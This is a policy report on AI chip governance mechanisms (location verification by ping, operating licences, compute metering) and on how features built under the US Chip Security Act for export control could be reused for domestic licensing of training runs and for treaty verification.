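# Repurposing AI chip governance features built for one objective to serve another

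## How AI chip governance features work and what reusing them means

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. Most are used in data centres that each hold thousands of them. A chip governance feature is a function in the chip's hardware, firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the device) or ordinary software that lets someone verify or restrict where the chip is or what its owner does with it. Chipmakers already ship some of the building blocks for commercial reasons, while the rest exist only as prototypes or designs. The most immediate use is enforcing export rules, but a feature that can prove where a chip is, or stop it working, could serve other purposes too.

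### Why chips are a point of control

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, base much of their case for governing hardware on the fact that chips must be manufactured, shipped, powered and cooled, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm and send it abroad for almost nothing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that computing power is measurable. Regulators can write rules based on the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model, although that number is only a rough proxy for what the model can do.

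Very few firms can make these chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory they use, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this concentration makes it feasible to track every new chip from the factory. Ownership is also concentrated. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

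Large AI data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the biggest, at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average draw of about 800 for the city of San Diego. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. They also find that hundreds of thousands to millions of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have no known owner. Chips therefore offer real but incomplete control, which may not last. Ansari expects the concentration of chipmaking, which makes this control possible, to erode between 2032 and 2036 as production spreads and developers learn to train models across scattered sites.

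### Three objectives

Export controls are national laws that restrict which goods may go to which countries and users. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them. The recurring problem with AI chips is diversion, when a controlled chip moves to a place or user that its export permission does not cover. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. The Chip Security Act, a bill that cleared a House committee in March 2026, would require some means of detecting diversion.

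Domestic licensing requires developers to report, or get permission for, certain AI training runs inside their own country. A 2023 US executive order required reports on any system that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Ansari points out that both rules relied on developers to report their own figures accurately.

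Treaty verification means checking that states keep an international agreement, using methods that each side trusts. No treaty limiting AI training exists yet. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work its inspectors would have to do into three jobs: stopping violations at monitored sites, bringing every new chip into a monitored site, and finding the chips already hidden elsewhere. Export-control officers worry about customers, and domestic regulators worry about companies within reach of their courts, but treaty inspectors have to satisfy governments that distrust one another and quite possibly the inspectors too.

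### Four features, step by step

The other governance features all depend on the root of trust, the small protected part of a chip that holds its secret key and determines which firmware the chip will run. Nvidia fuses keys into the H100's silicon at manufacture, and at power-up the chip checks that its firmware carries a valid signature before running it. The signer creates the signature with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Nobody can forge a signature without the private key.

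A chip that holds a private key can produce an attestation, which is a signed statement about its identity, firmware or state. For example, the chip can measure which firmware it has loaded and sign the result. A verifier with the public key confirms that the statement came from that chip and compares the firmware with an approved version. The attestation doesn't show where the chip is or who owns it. All four features also share a weakness. O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, whereas governance treats the user, who physically holds the chip, as a possible attacker. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key.

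Ping-based location verification bounds a chip's distance from a trusted server by timing a signed reply. A server at a known site sends the chip a fresh challenge and starts a clock. The chip signs the challenge and returns it. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this chip answered and how long the exchange took. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *R* milliseconds, the chip's distance *D* from the server obeys

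*D* ≤ (*R* / 2) × 200 km.

If a signal takes 8 milliseconds to reach a chip and return, it travels for at most 4 milliseconds each way, so at 200 km per millisecond the chip must be within 800 km of the server that timed it. If the owner delays the reply, the circle only gets wider. Ordinary internet routing also widens it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, a straight-line distance of about 7,500 km. Every extra millisecond in the round trip, including time the chip spends signing, adds 100 km to the bound.

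A radio or satellite link can be faster than fibre, approaching the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond. A verifier worried about such a link should treat the same 8-millisecond round trip as a distance of up to 1,200 km. No signal can travel faster than light, but IAPS suspects that this stricter test would fail, perhaps more than half the time, to clear chips that are where their owners say they are.

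A chip that answers a server within 8 milliseconds is within about 800 km of it, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in fiber. A server in Seoul cannot rule out China with that result, because Qingdao is only about 600 km away. It would need a reply within 6 milliseconds, or within 4 under the stricter assumption that the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Combining measurements from several servers narrows down the location. The method does not work on a chip in a crate, because the chip must be running and online to answer (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). It also fails if the chip's key is stolen, because the thief can load it onto another device near the server.

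An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip stops or slows down. O'Gara and colleagues divide the mechanism into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The issuer writes a short file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a set amount of work, then signs it with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key in memory that its owner cannot rewrite. It rejects forgeries, files that name a different chip, and files older than the last one it accepted. The meter then counts down, for example in clock cycles, and at zero the throttle restricts the chip. Under one RAND proposal that Ansari cites, the chip falls to 1% of its performance. Intel already sells a similar system, Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock processor features.

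In attestation, the chip signs a message and an outsider checks the signature; licensing reverses these roles. A location ping therefore gives its operator information, while whoever holds the secret keys that authorise licences (key custody) can influence whether the chip keeps working. They can revoke permission for a chip already sold by declining to renew its licence.

Workload measurement tracks what a chip has been doing. The simplest version is compute accounting, in which meters count clock cycles or arithmetic operations and the chip signs the total. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips, but Ansari judges that they would be weak against a determined cheat, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can reach them. A verifier also learns little from one chip's total about a training run that spans thousands of chips,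 so it has to add up the totals and know that none is missing. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could pass off the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10<sup>22</sup>. More ambitious versions classify the type of work. Classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs on cooperative systems, but nobody has tested them systematically against people disguising their workloads.

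Ansari rates software-based location checks as near-term but says tamper-resistant metering and hardware-enforced licences still need research. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes combining such functions in one programmable, updatable mechanism, the flexHEG, that could act as a trusted third party between states.

### What counts as reuse

In this report, reusing a chip governance feature means keeping the hardware the same while changing at least one of five things: the question someone asks of the chip, who asks it, who holds the keys, the legal authority behind the request, or the adversary the feature has to resist. For example, an American company might sell an AI chip to a data centre in Malaysia on condition that the chip responds to location pings, and changing any of the five would count as reusing that feature.

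| What changes | Original use | New use of the same chip |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the chip still outside China? | How many such chips are running at this one site? |
| Who asks | The exporter, reporting to BIS | The maker's sales department |
| Key custody | The chipmaker alone | Several governments that must sign together |
| Legal authority | A condition of a US export licence | A Malaysian statute, or a treaty |
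| Adversary | A reseller afraid of getting caught | A state that holds the chip and does not mind getting caught |

Changing any one row creates a new use, even if the other four stay the same. A customs check that counts the chips at a site can also detect large training clusters. IAPS explicitly lists this use, which requires much finer resolution than telling one country from another. A sales department that reads the same replies can use them to enforce commercial terms. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have wired gaming chips together for AI training in breach of Nvidia's conditions, and that chipmakers may gain from monitoring for this. Moving the keys doesn't change the replies, but the chipmaker and the government with jurisdiction over it can no longer start or refuse a check alone. Changing the legal authority changes what the data centre may decline to answer, where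 it can appeal, and what consequences it faces for a bad answer.

The last row, a change of adversary, is the easiest to overlook because it can happen without any change to the code. IAPS sorts adversaries into three classes and matches each to a use. In domestic regulation, they are mostly companies that spend little on cheating and fear being caught. In export control against large international firms, they are better funded but still want to avoid detection. In treaty verification and the hardest export cases, they can be willing to spend heavily and unconcerned about detection. A chip that is secure enough against a reseller may therefore be worthless as evidence for treaty verification if a national laboratory has it.

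Under a treaty, the manufacturer also comes under suspicion, because the other party cannot assume, as BIS can, that an American chipmaker is on its side. Ansari thinks even a capable state would struggle to tamper with thousands of chips one by one, and considers a back door inserted at the design, foundry or packaging stage the more serious threat.

### Planned reuse, mission creep and two opposed claims

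Some proposals plan for reuse by setting out later uses from the start. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) presents export enforcement as the promising near-term application, followed by domestic regulation and international agreements, and adds that once the features are in the chips they "need not be used immediately". Mission creep, which some authors call function creep, is the spread of a tool or power beyond the purpose for which people accepted it.

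A planned expansion of a chip governance feature and an unplanned repurposing can use identical engineering. The difference is what someone agreed to, so it matters who that someone is. A Malaysian buyer who accepted location pings as a condition of getting chips may never have consented to anything more, even if a Washington think tank published the whole sequence of uses in 2024. O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to build tools that governments can adopt or leave alone as risks change. They also warn that regulators with too much information about chips and too much power over them could slide into surveillance and overreach. Both points concern governments' freedom to change how they use the tools. The precedent that worries people is the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which was promoted as a security improvement but contained a back door through which officials could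 read private data.

Starting with export control could help or hinder later international cooperation on AI. Avellar and Grunewald hold that export enforcement offers a narrow setting in which to test mechanisms that broader AI agreements might need, while bringing enough benefit in the meantime to justify itself. The opposing view is that governments that first encounter chip verification as an American tool for denying them chips will not want to rely on it. The main support for this view is Ansari's prediction that states will reject any design that concentrates enforcement power in a single country, regardless of its technical merit. Yet Ansari also recommends building in layers, with enforcement between pairs of states as a foundation for a multilateral treaty, which lends some support to the first view.

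*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a state enforcing its own export controls does not need a mechanism that other states trust. This lets the first features arrive sooner, but it also means that engineers can ship them without the trust of other states, which a treaty would require. This matters more the longer the first design stays in service, and chips are slow to replace. One estimate that Ansari uses allows up to four years to develop such mechanisms and four more for them to spread widely enough to matter.

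## What export controls are putting in place

That first design will probably be whatever satisfies the Chip Security Act. The bill has the narrow aim of catching diversion, but checking every exported chip requires servers, records, reports and people, all of which could outlast that aim.

### How many chips go missing

Congress took up the bill because controlled chips keep reaching China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips there during 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours location checks, cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion worth of controlled Nvidia chips entered China in three months of 2025.

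These totals are uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed a little over ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum, and researchers base statistical models on them. Nobody knows what share of the trade the known schemes represent. The true total is twice the known amount if half the trade is hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90% is.

The supply chain makes diversion easy to hide. American firms design most of the chips, but foreign factories make them, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that will use it. BIS looks for diversion with licensing data, intelligence, tips and visits to some buyers, but none of these gives it a routine way to check where a particular chip is.

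### What the Chip Security Act would require

The 15 July 2025 redraft of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) covers chips under US export-control codes 3A090 and 3A001.z, computers and other products under 4A090 and 4A003.z, and anything in a successor category. The Secretary of Commerce may narrow the list to products that companies market for AI data centres. The rule applies only when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. It therefore excludes chips that never leave the United States and, at least until their owners pass them on, chips already in foreign data centres.

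Commerce could accept four kinds of "chip security mechanism". An exporter could arrange periodic audits or inventories at the approved site. An American company that keeps secure control of its chips abroad could periodically certify that it can account for all of them. Ping-based location verification through a trusted server also qualifies, as does any other method that the Secretary finds can locate a chip with "significant confidence". Audits and certifications don't rely on chip features, so Commerce could carry out the Act without requiring new ones. Under a clause in the July 2025 draft, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to mandate location verification in hardware.

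The certification option could make the system very uneven. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft runs chips in its own foreign data centres, it might satisfy Commerce with a signed statement. A cloud company based in Malaysia or Singapore could not certify for itself and would be subject to the audits or pings. Checks would then be concentrated on the customers Washington trusts least, with the fewest on the companies that own the most chips. That would be a poor starting point for later monitoring of large-scale AI development in general.

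The bill's verification requirement changed as it moved through Congress. The 2025 drafts called for location verification, and by the end of August a U.S. House (2025) amendment had softened this to a mechanism that "permits" it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 text, quoted at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), instead calls for reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". This is easier to verify, because showing that a chip is somewhere in Malaysia would be enough, even if nobody could tell which data centre it was in. It is also less useful to anyone who later wants to count the chips at a particular site.

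The reporting duty, by contrast, became broader. Under the 2025 wording, a licence holder had to tell BIS if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. A chip that stopped responding did not by itself require a report. Under the March 2026 text, Commerce must write a rule requiring a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, so a continued lack of response would have to be reported. BIS would presumably also receive a steady flow of reports about chips whose owners had only unplugged them or changed their networks.

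Commerce would then assess whether stronger mechanisms are worth requiring. The 2025 drafting described what it would look for very broadly, which matters to anyone who later wants to use the mechanisms for another purpose. The items listed in the U.S. House draft include workload verification and methods to "modify the functionality" of chips that someone has acquired illegally, but the draft runs deleted and new wording together, so it is hard to tell which items its drafters meant to keep. One listed aim of the stronger mechanisms is to achieve "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the Secretary considers appropriate. If similar wording reaches the final Act, Commerce could justify a new use without stretching the anti-smuggling law very far.

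Under the same draft, however, nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing stops a device working outside an approved area). Read literally, this clause only means that the Act does not order Commerce to require a kill switch. It does not prohibit Commerce from doing so, and an official who wanted one could argue that the choice remained open.

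Section 6(c) of the bill's March 2026 text would also let Commerce record the location and end user of every exported chip the Act covers. This would be the legal basis for a chip registry, a database of each chip's identity, owner and approved location. Keeping the record is optional, as it was in the 2025 text. Under the 2025 wording, Commerce could also require licence holders to supply the information. Rehman, who has no legal training, wants the record to be mandatory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

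Rehman also objects to the bill's use of the word "periodic" to describe audits. An owner who knows when auditors are coming can move chips off-site, or bring them back, before the visit. Nuclear inspectors guard against similar evasion by making some visits at random or at short notice. The bill doesn't prevent Commerce from ordering surprise audits, but it doesn't require them.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
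|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| What a mechanism must show | The chip's location | Whether someone has diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
| What triggers a report to BIS | Credible information of diversion or tampering | Any failure to confirm that the chip is not in a destination of concern |
| Start of reporting duty | Within 180 days | Within one year |
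| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | It must require them within two more years | It may require them within two more years |
| Record of location and end user | Optional | Optional |

If the President signs the March 2026 version into law in December 2026, the basic checks would be due by December 2027 and stronger ones could arrive as late as December 2030. Commerce could move faster. Rehman suspects that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines.

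### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the think tank American Compass. Its supporters then looked for a larger bill to attach it to. The obvious choice was the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, because Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century. In July, Senator Banks's office, in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), circulated a press report that the Senate's NDAA would include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the plan within days, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

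A more cautious text was also circulating in the House, an amendment that Huizenga (2026), a Michigan congressman, drafted in June. It starts with an assessment and a report to Congress. The assessment would look for ways to verify whether someone has illegally diverted *or accessed* a chip. Verifying access takes more than knowing where a chip is. A Chinese company can rent time on a chip in Malaysia that has never moved, so a checker also needs to know who is using it.

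In November, allegations of Chinese spying connected with Nvidia gave all three bills momentum, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). The administration was less keen, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bills to the NDAA. This was the last approval they needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

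As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was on its way into the defence bill, which almost always passes, but it was not yet law. Negotiators had not published the final text and may have changed the act's provisions. They softened the MATCH Act's rules on servicing equipment during the talks, and in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to strip a different chip measure from the defence bill.

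### Which checks actually work

Commerce can choose among four kinds of mechanism, and the methods differ greatly in how hard they are to fool. In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares them. Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner.

The researchers considered physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pinging and "topology-based" methods, which estimate a chip's location from the networks it connects to. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends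 that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

This test is stricter than the bill. Under the July 2025 wording, Commerce could accept a company's own certification. Faisal describes the measure headed for the defence bill as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", and inventory tools are among the methods CSET rejected. If Commerce follows CSET, it will need a network of trusted servers and chips able to answer them, whereas if it accepts paperwork, it will only need a system for filing it. Both would comply with the statute, so what a future regulator or treaty body inherits depends on a rule that Commerce has yet to write.

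To choose between the two methods that passed, pings and physical inspections, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. This is strong evidence in favour of pings for export control, though it depends on how the researchers modelled smuggling, about which little is certain. The ranking might not hold for other purposes, because an inspector in a data centre can count the machines and see how the owner has wired them together, which a ping can't reveal. Even for smuggling, CSET wants inspections to supplement pings, especially to follow up a suspicious one.

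CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). To reach that accuracy, a server must time the reply to within about a third of a millisecond. Pings can therefore distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen, but they can't reliably separate neighbouring data centres, and they don't show who is using the chip.

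### Nvidia's own software

Chip companies argued for much of the debate that the technology wasn't ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and AMD, called the bill's features "complex, costly, and unproven", according to the news story *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. But Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's backers, that the tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report that Newsroom America summarised in November 2026. This is an account of a private conversation, but it is consistent with Nvidia's announcement in December 2025 of location technology that could meet some of the requirements.

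On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require this technology, called Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The software uses telemetry (operating data from the servers) and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

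Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have moved into China in two years, and a tiny fraction of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The signed attestations it relies on work only on Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to a report relayed by Voltgrid News. A well-funded adversary could still make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

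Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, what happens to a customer who refuses, or whether BIS will see any data outside an audit. For now, customers' reason to agree is commercial. In Southeast Asia, cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. If the Act passes and Commerce accepts Fleet Intelligence as a mechanism, the same software, running on the same chips, will become a means of complying with federal law.

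### What would be left for others to use

The table groups the assets that a later user might want by whether the bill requires, permits or omits them. It uses the March 2026 text, plus the July 2025 draft for points that only the draft settles.

| Asset | Position under the bill | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Required, within one year | Exporters file reports and BIS receives them |
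| Trusted servers | Permitted, as part of the ping option | Open: the 2025 draft names no operator |
| Chip registry | Permitted, under section 6(c) | Commerce |
| Chip keys | Left out, though secure pings depend on them | The chipmaker |
| Firmware channel | Left out, though the ping option allows mechanisms in software or firmware | The chipmaker |
| Trained staff | Left out: the 2025 draft creates no posts and provides no money | BIS, and the chipmaker's compliance teams |
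| Power to disable a chip | Left out: the 2025 draft does not direct Commerce to require it | Nobody, under this Act |

Congress would firmly require only the duty to report. Nvidia already controls most of the technology that makes location checks work, including the keys and the firmware channel. It is also hiring a chief compliance officer and has set up a national security team whose members have worked in government. A regulator, foreign government or treaty body that wanted to run its own checks would need Nvidia's cooperation or a law compelling it.

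Commerce would control the registry if it chose to start one. Delay would harm the registry more than any other asset. Commerce can improve a server network or rewrite a reporting rule in 2030 and lose little by waiting, but it would struggle to reconstruct where a chip that left the factory in 2027 has been, particularly after two or three resales.

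## Reuse for domestic licensing and reporting of training runs

If the United States later decides to license large training runs, the licensing agency would want to know who owns enough chips to train a frontier model. If Commerce starts the registry under the Chip Security Act, its list of chips, owners and addresses would omit clusters in the United States, because the Act applies only to chips that go abroad.

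### What carries over from export control

The revoked 2023 executive order suggests what such an agency might look for. According to Ansari, it set reporting rules for cloud companies hosting clusters that could perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so the speed threshold equals roughly 100,000 H100s. An agency could estimate a cluster's speed from registry entries that give the model and number of chips at an address. It could learn little about the networking, because an export record does not show how the owner wired the chips together.

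Location is even less informative. A cluster at the order's limit of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, running at full speed, needs 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 12 days, to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that triggered a report on a training run. Its owner could instead spend those 12 days on inference, running finished models to answer customers' requests, and the chips would respond to location pings identically. A ping can show which country's law applies, but a regulator rarely needs a chip feature to learn that about a data centre on its own territory, because the site already has a street address and an electricity meter.

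The chips in American data centres probably have most of the hardware they would need to respond to pings, since Nvidia fuses keys into its chips at manufacture, before anyone knows where they will end up. But domestic owners have no duty to switch the function on, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement doesn't cover them. A domestic regulator would need a new law or rule to get the same responses from a cluster in Texas.

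The export mandate would cover a data centre in Frankfurt full of American chips, and the EU's AI Act already sets a training-compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But exporters would report to BIS, so the US government could have a better record of Europe's large clusters than the European Commission. The Commission would have to negotiate for that data, or the EU would have to pass its own law to collect it. If Commerce accepts audits or company certifications instead of pings, the chips in Frankfurt may have no working feature to reuse.

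The chipmaker's firmware channel, which the bill doesn't mention, could be more useful to a licensing agency than anything the bill requires. *Part II*, the technical volume of the flexHEG reports (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), suggests that new firmware might add operating licences to existing chips. A regulator could renew a chip's licence only after auditors received evidence that the owner was following the rules, which would turn the operating licence into a training licence without replacing any hardware. A skilled attacker might defeat this scheme by disturbing the chip's voltage at the moment it checks the firmware's signature, but a company that fears its own country's courts has less reason to try than a smuggler does.

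Such a scheme would let the regulator halt a data centre without first going to court. It would also make the regulator dependent on Nvidia, which signs the firmware. The auditors would still need to know how much computing each training run had used.

### Counting operations across many chips

No government can currently check that figure for itself, so regulators rely on what developers report. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer with its own data centre, which could claim that 80% of its computing goes to inference and 20% to training when the whole site is working on one large training run. If the developer rented the chips, the cloud company might notice from the network connections that they were all working together. Even then, the developer could present one long run as several unrelated runs done one after another.

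Their solution is to put a processor, the Interlock, between each chip and the network, so that everything the chip sends or receives passes through it. One way to build it might be to modify the network interface controller, which already connects each chip to the others. The Interlock counts its own chip's operations and logs the operations on other chips that could have influenced the data its chip now holds.

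At the start, the operator turns every chip off for long enough to erase its memory. Each Interlock then creates a new session ID and sets its counter to zero. Whenever a chip sends data, its Interlock attaches its entire log. The receiving Interlock adds any new sources to its own log and, for sources already listed, keeps the higher number.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The true total is 3,000. If each chip kept only a single running total, B would return a result marked 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 to get 5,000, counting its own work twice. The log avoids this because A can identify its own entry when it comes back. The table adds a final step in which A performs another 500 operations.

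| Step | Log on chip A | Log on chip B | Latest total from the log | Latest total with one running tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| B sends its result back to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
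| A performs 500 more | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,500 | 5,500 |

After the last step, B still lists 2,000 for A, which is correct because A's extra 500 operations cannot have affected anything B holds until A sends more data. Keeping the higher number is safe because a chip's count only goes up, so the higher number is the more recent one.

A single tally would soon be far too high, because chips in a training run constantly exchange results. If two chips each started with a tally of 1,000 and swapped results ten times without doing any more work, the tally would double at every swap and each chip would show 1,024,000, when the true total was still 2,000.

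Logging every source separately adds little data. Petrie and Aarne allow 16 bytes for a session ID and 12 for the count, or about 30 megabytes for a million chips, while chips typically send each other gigabytes at a time. When a developer exports a finished model, the Interlock can attach a signed certificate containing the full log, so that anyone who later combines the model with other work can avoid counting the same operations twice.

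The total is closer to an upper bound than an exact measure. It includes every operation that *could* have influenced the model, even if it made no difference, but it can miss work that a chip did and then discarded without sending. Counting this broadly would help a regulator address a known loophole. Ansari describes how a developer could train a large "teacher" model above a legal threshold, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. If the teacher's outputs carried its log, the smaller model's total would include the teacher's.

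This assumes that each Interlock can reliably count its own chip's operations, which is the hardest part. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the chip's performance counters, scanning the code it runs or estimating the count from its power use. Ansari thinks that in the near term regulators could repurpose the existing counters, despite their weakness, for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and keep tamper-proof designs for international verification.

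### A cap with a three-month delay

A developer could also try to hide earlier training by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a "new" run as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would have the Interlock record a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change) of any data that comes in from outside. An auditor could then vouch for the data with that hash, for example by sampling it and checking that people wrote it. Without an auditor's approval, the developer would have to show that the hash had existed for some minimum time, perhaps by pointing to an old entry in a public blockchain. The Interlock could let in small amounts of unexplained data immediately if it kept a running total.

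In their example, the system halts any run at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and imposes a three-month delay on outside data. To reach 10<sup>27</sup>, a developer would have to save its model at the cap, wait three months and start again. They calculate that this would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. But reaching 10<sup>27</sup> takes ten runs with only nine restarts between them, so the delays add 27 months.

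Each run would also take about 12 days on the cluster described above, adding nearly four months for all ten and bringing the whole project to about 31 months. Without the cap, the project would take less than four months.

During one model's three-month delay, however, the developer could use its chips to train others. The rule slows the growth of any single model without limiting a company's total computing, so it suits a law that licenses individual training runs better than one meant to slow a whole company. It would also delay the use of legitimate new data, such as conversations with users, whenever no auditor had vouched for it.

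Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop developers combining runs in parallel, because chips working on the same model need to exchange results much faster than that.

### What current law and the 2026 proposals rely on

American states have begun to regulate frontier developers without using chip governance features. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to define a frontier model. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the California law requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and reports of serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for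 a first violation. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, both states already require system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks.

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

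A developer can comply with all three laws using documents, incident reports and auditors. The compute threshold matters little in practice, since nobody seriously doubts that the largest developers exceed it. An incident log from the chips might be more useful to state regulators than a count of computation. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips could store records of their work locally, like an aircraft's black box, and that the owner would hand over the records only after an incident. A regulator could then check a developer's 72-hour report against them. The records might take skilled engineers a long time to read. They might also expose trade secrets, though delaying regulators' access would reduce that risk.

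Proposals for federal law are more ambitious, but the main ones from 2026 also depend on people inside the companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), set out five elements for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing, and the government could block internal training runs as well as commercial releases (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices.

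The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the combined effect as close to a licence to train, though the licence would depend mainly on what a model can do. In September Amodei suggested limiting the computing that companies use for capabilities research, which a chip-level count could have helped to enforce. By November he preferred that a qualified agency hold back models that cross capability thresholds without matching safety and security, because he thought this would reward companies for making models safer.

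Chips appear in Amodei's outline only in connection with China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the Chip Security Act among three bills that Amodei supports to address the worry that domestic rules would let China catch up. The outline backs checks on chips abroad but, domestically, it backs evaluators in offices.

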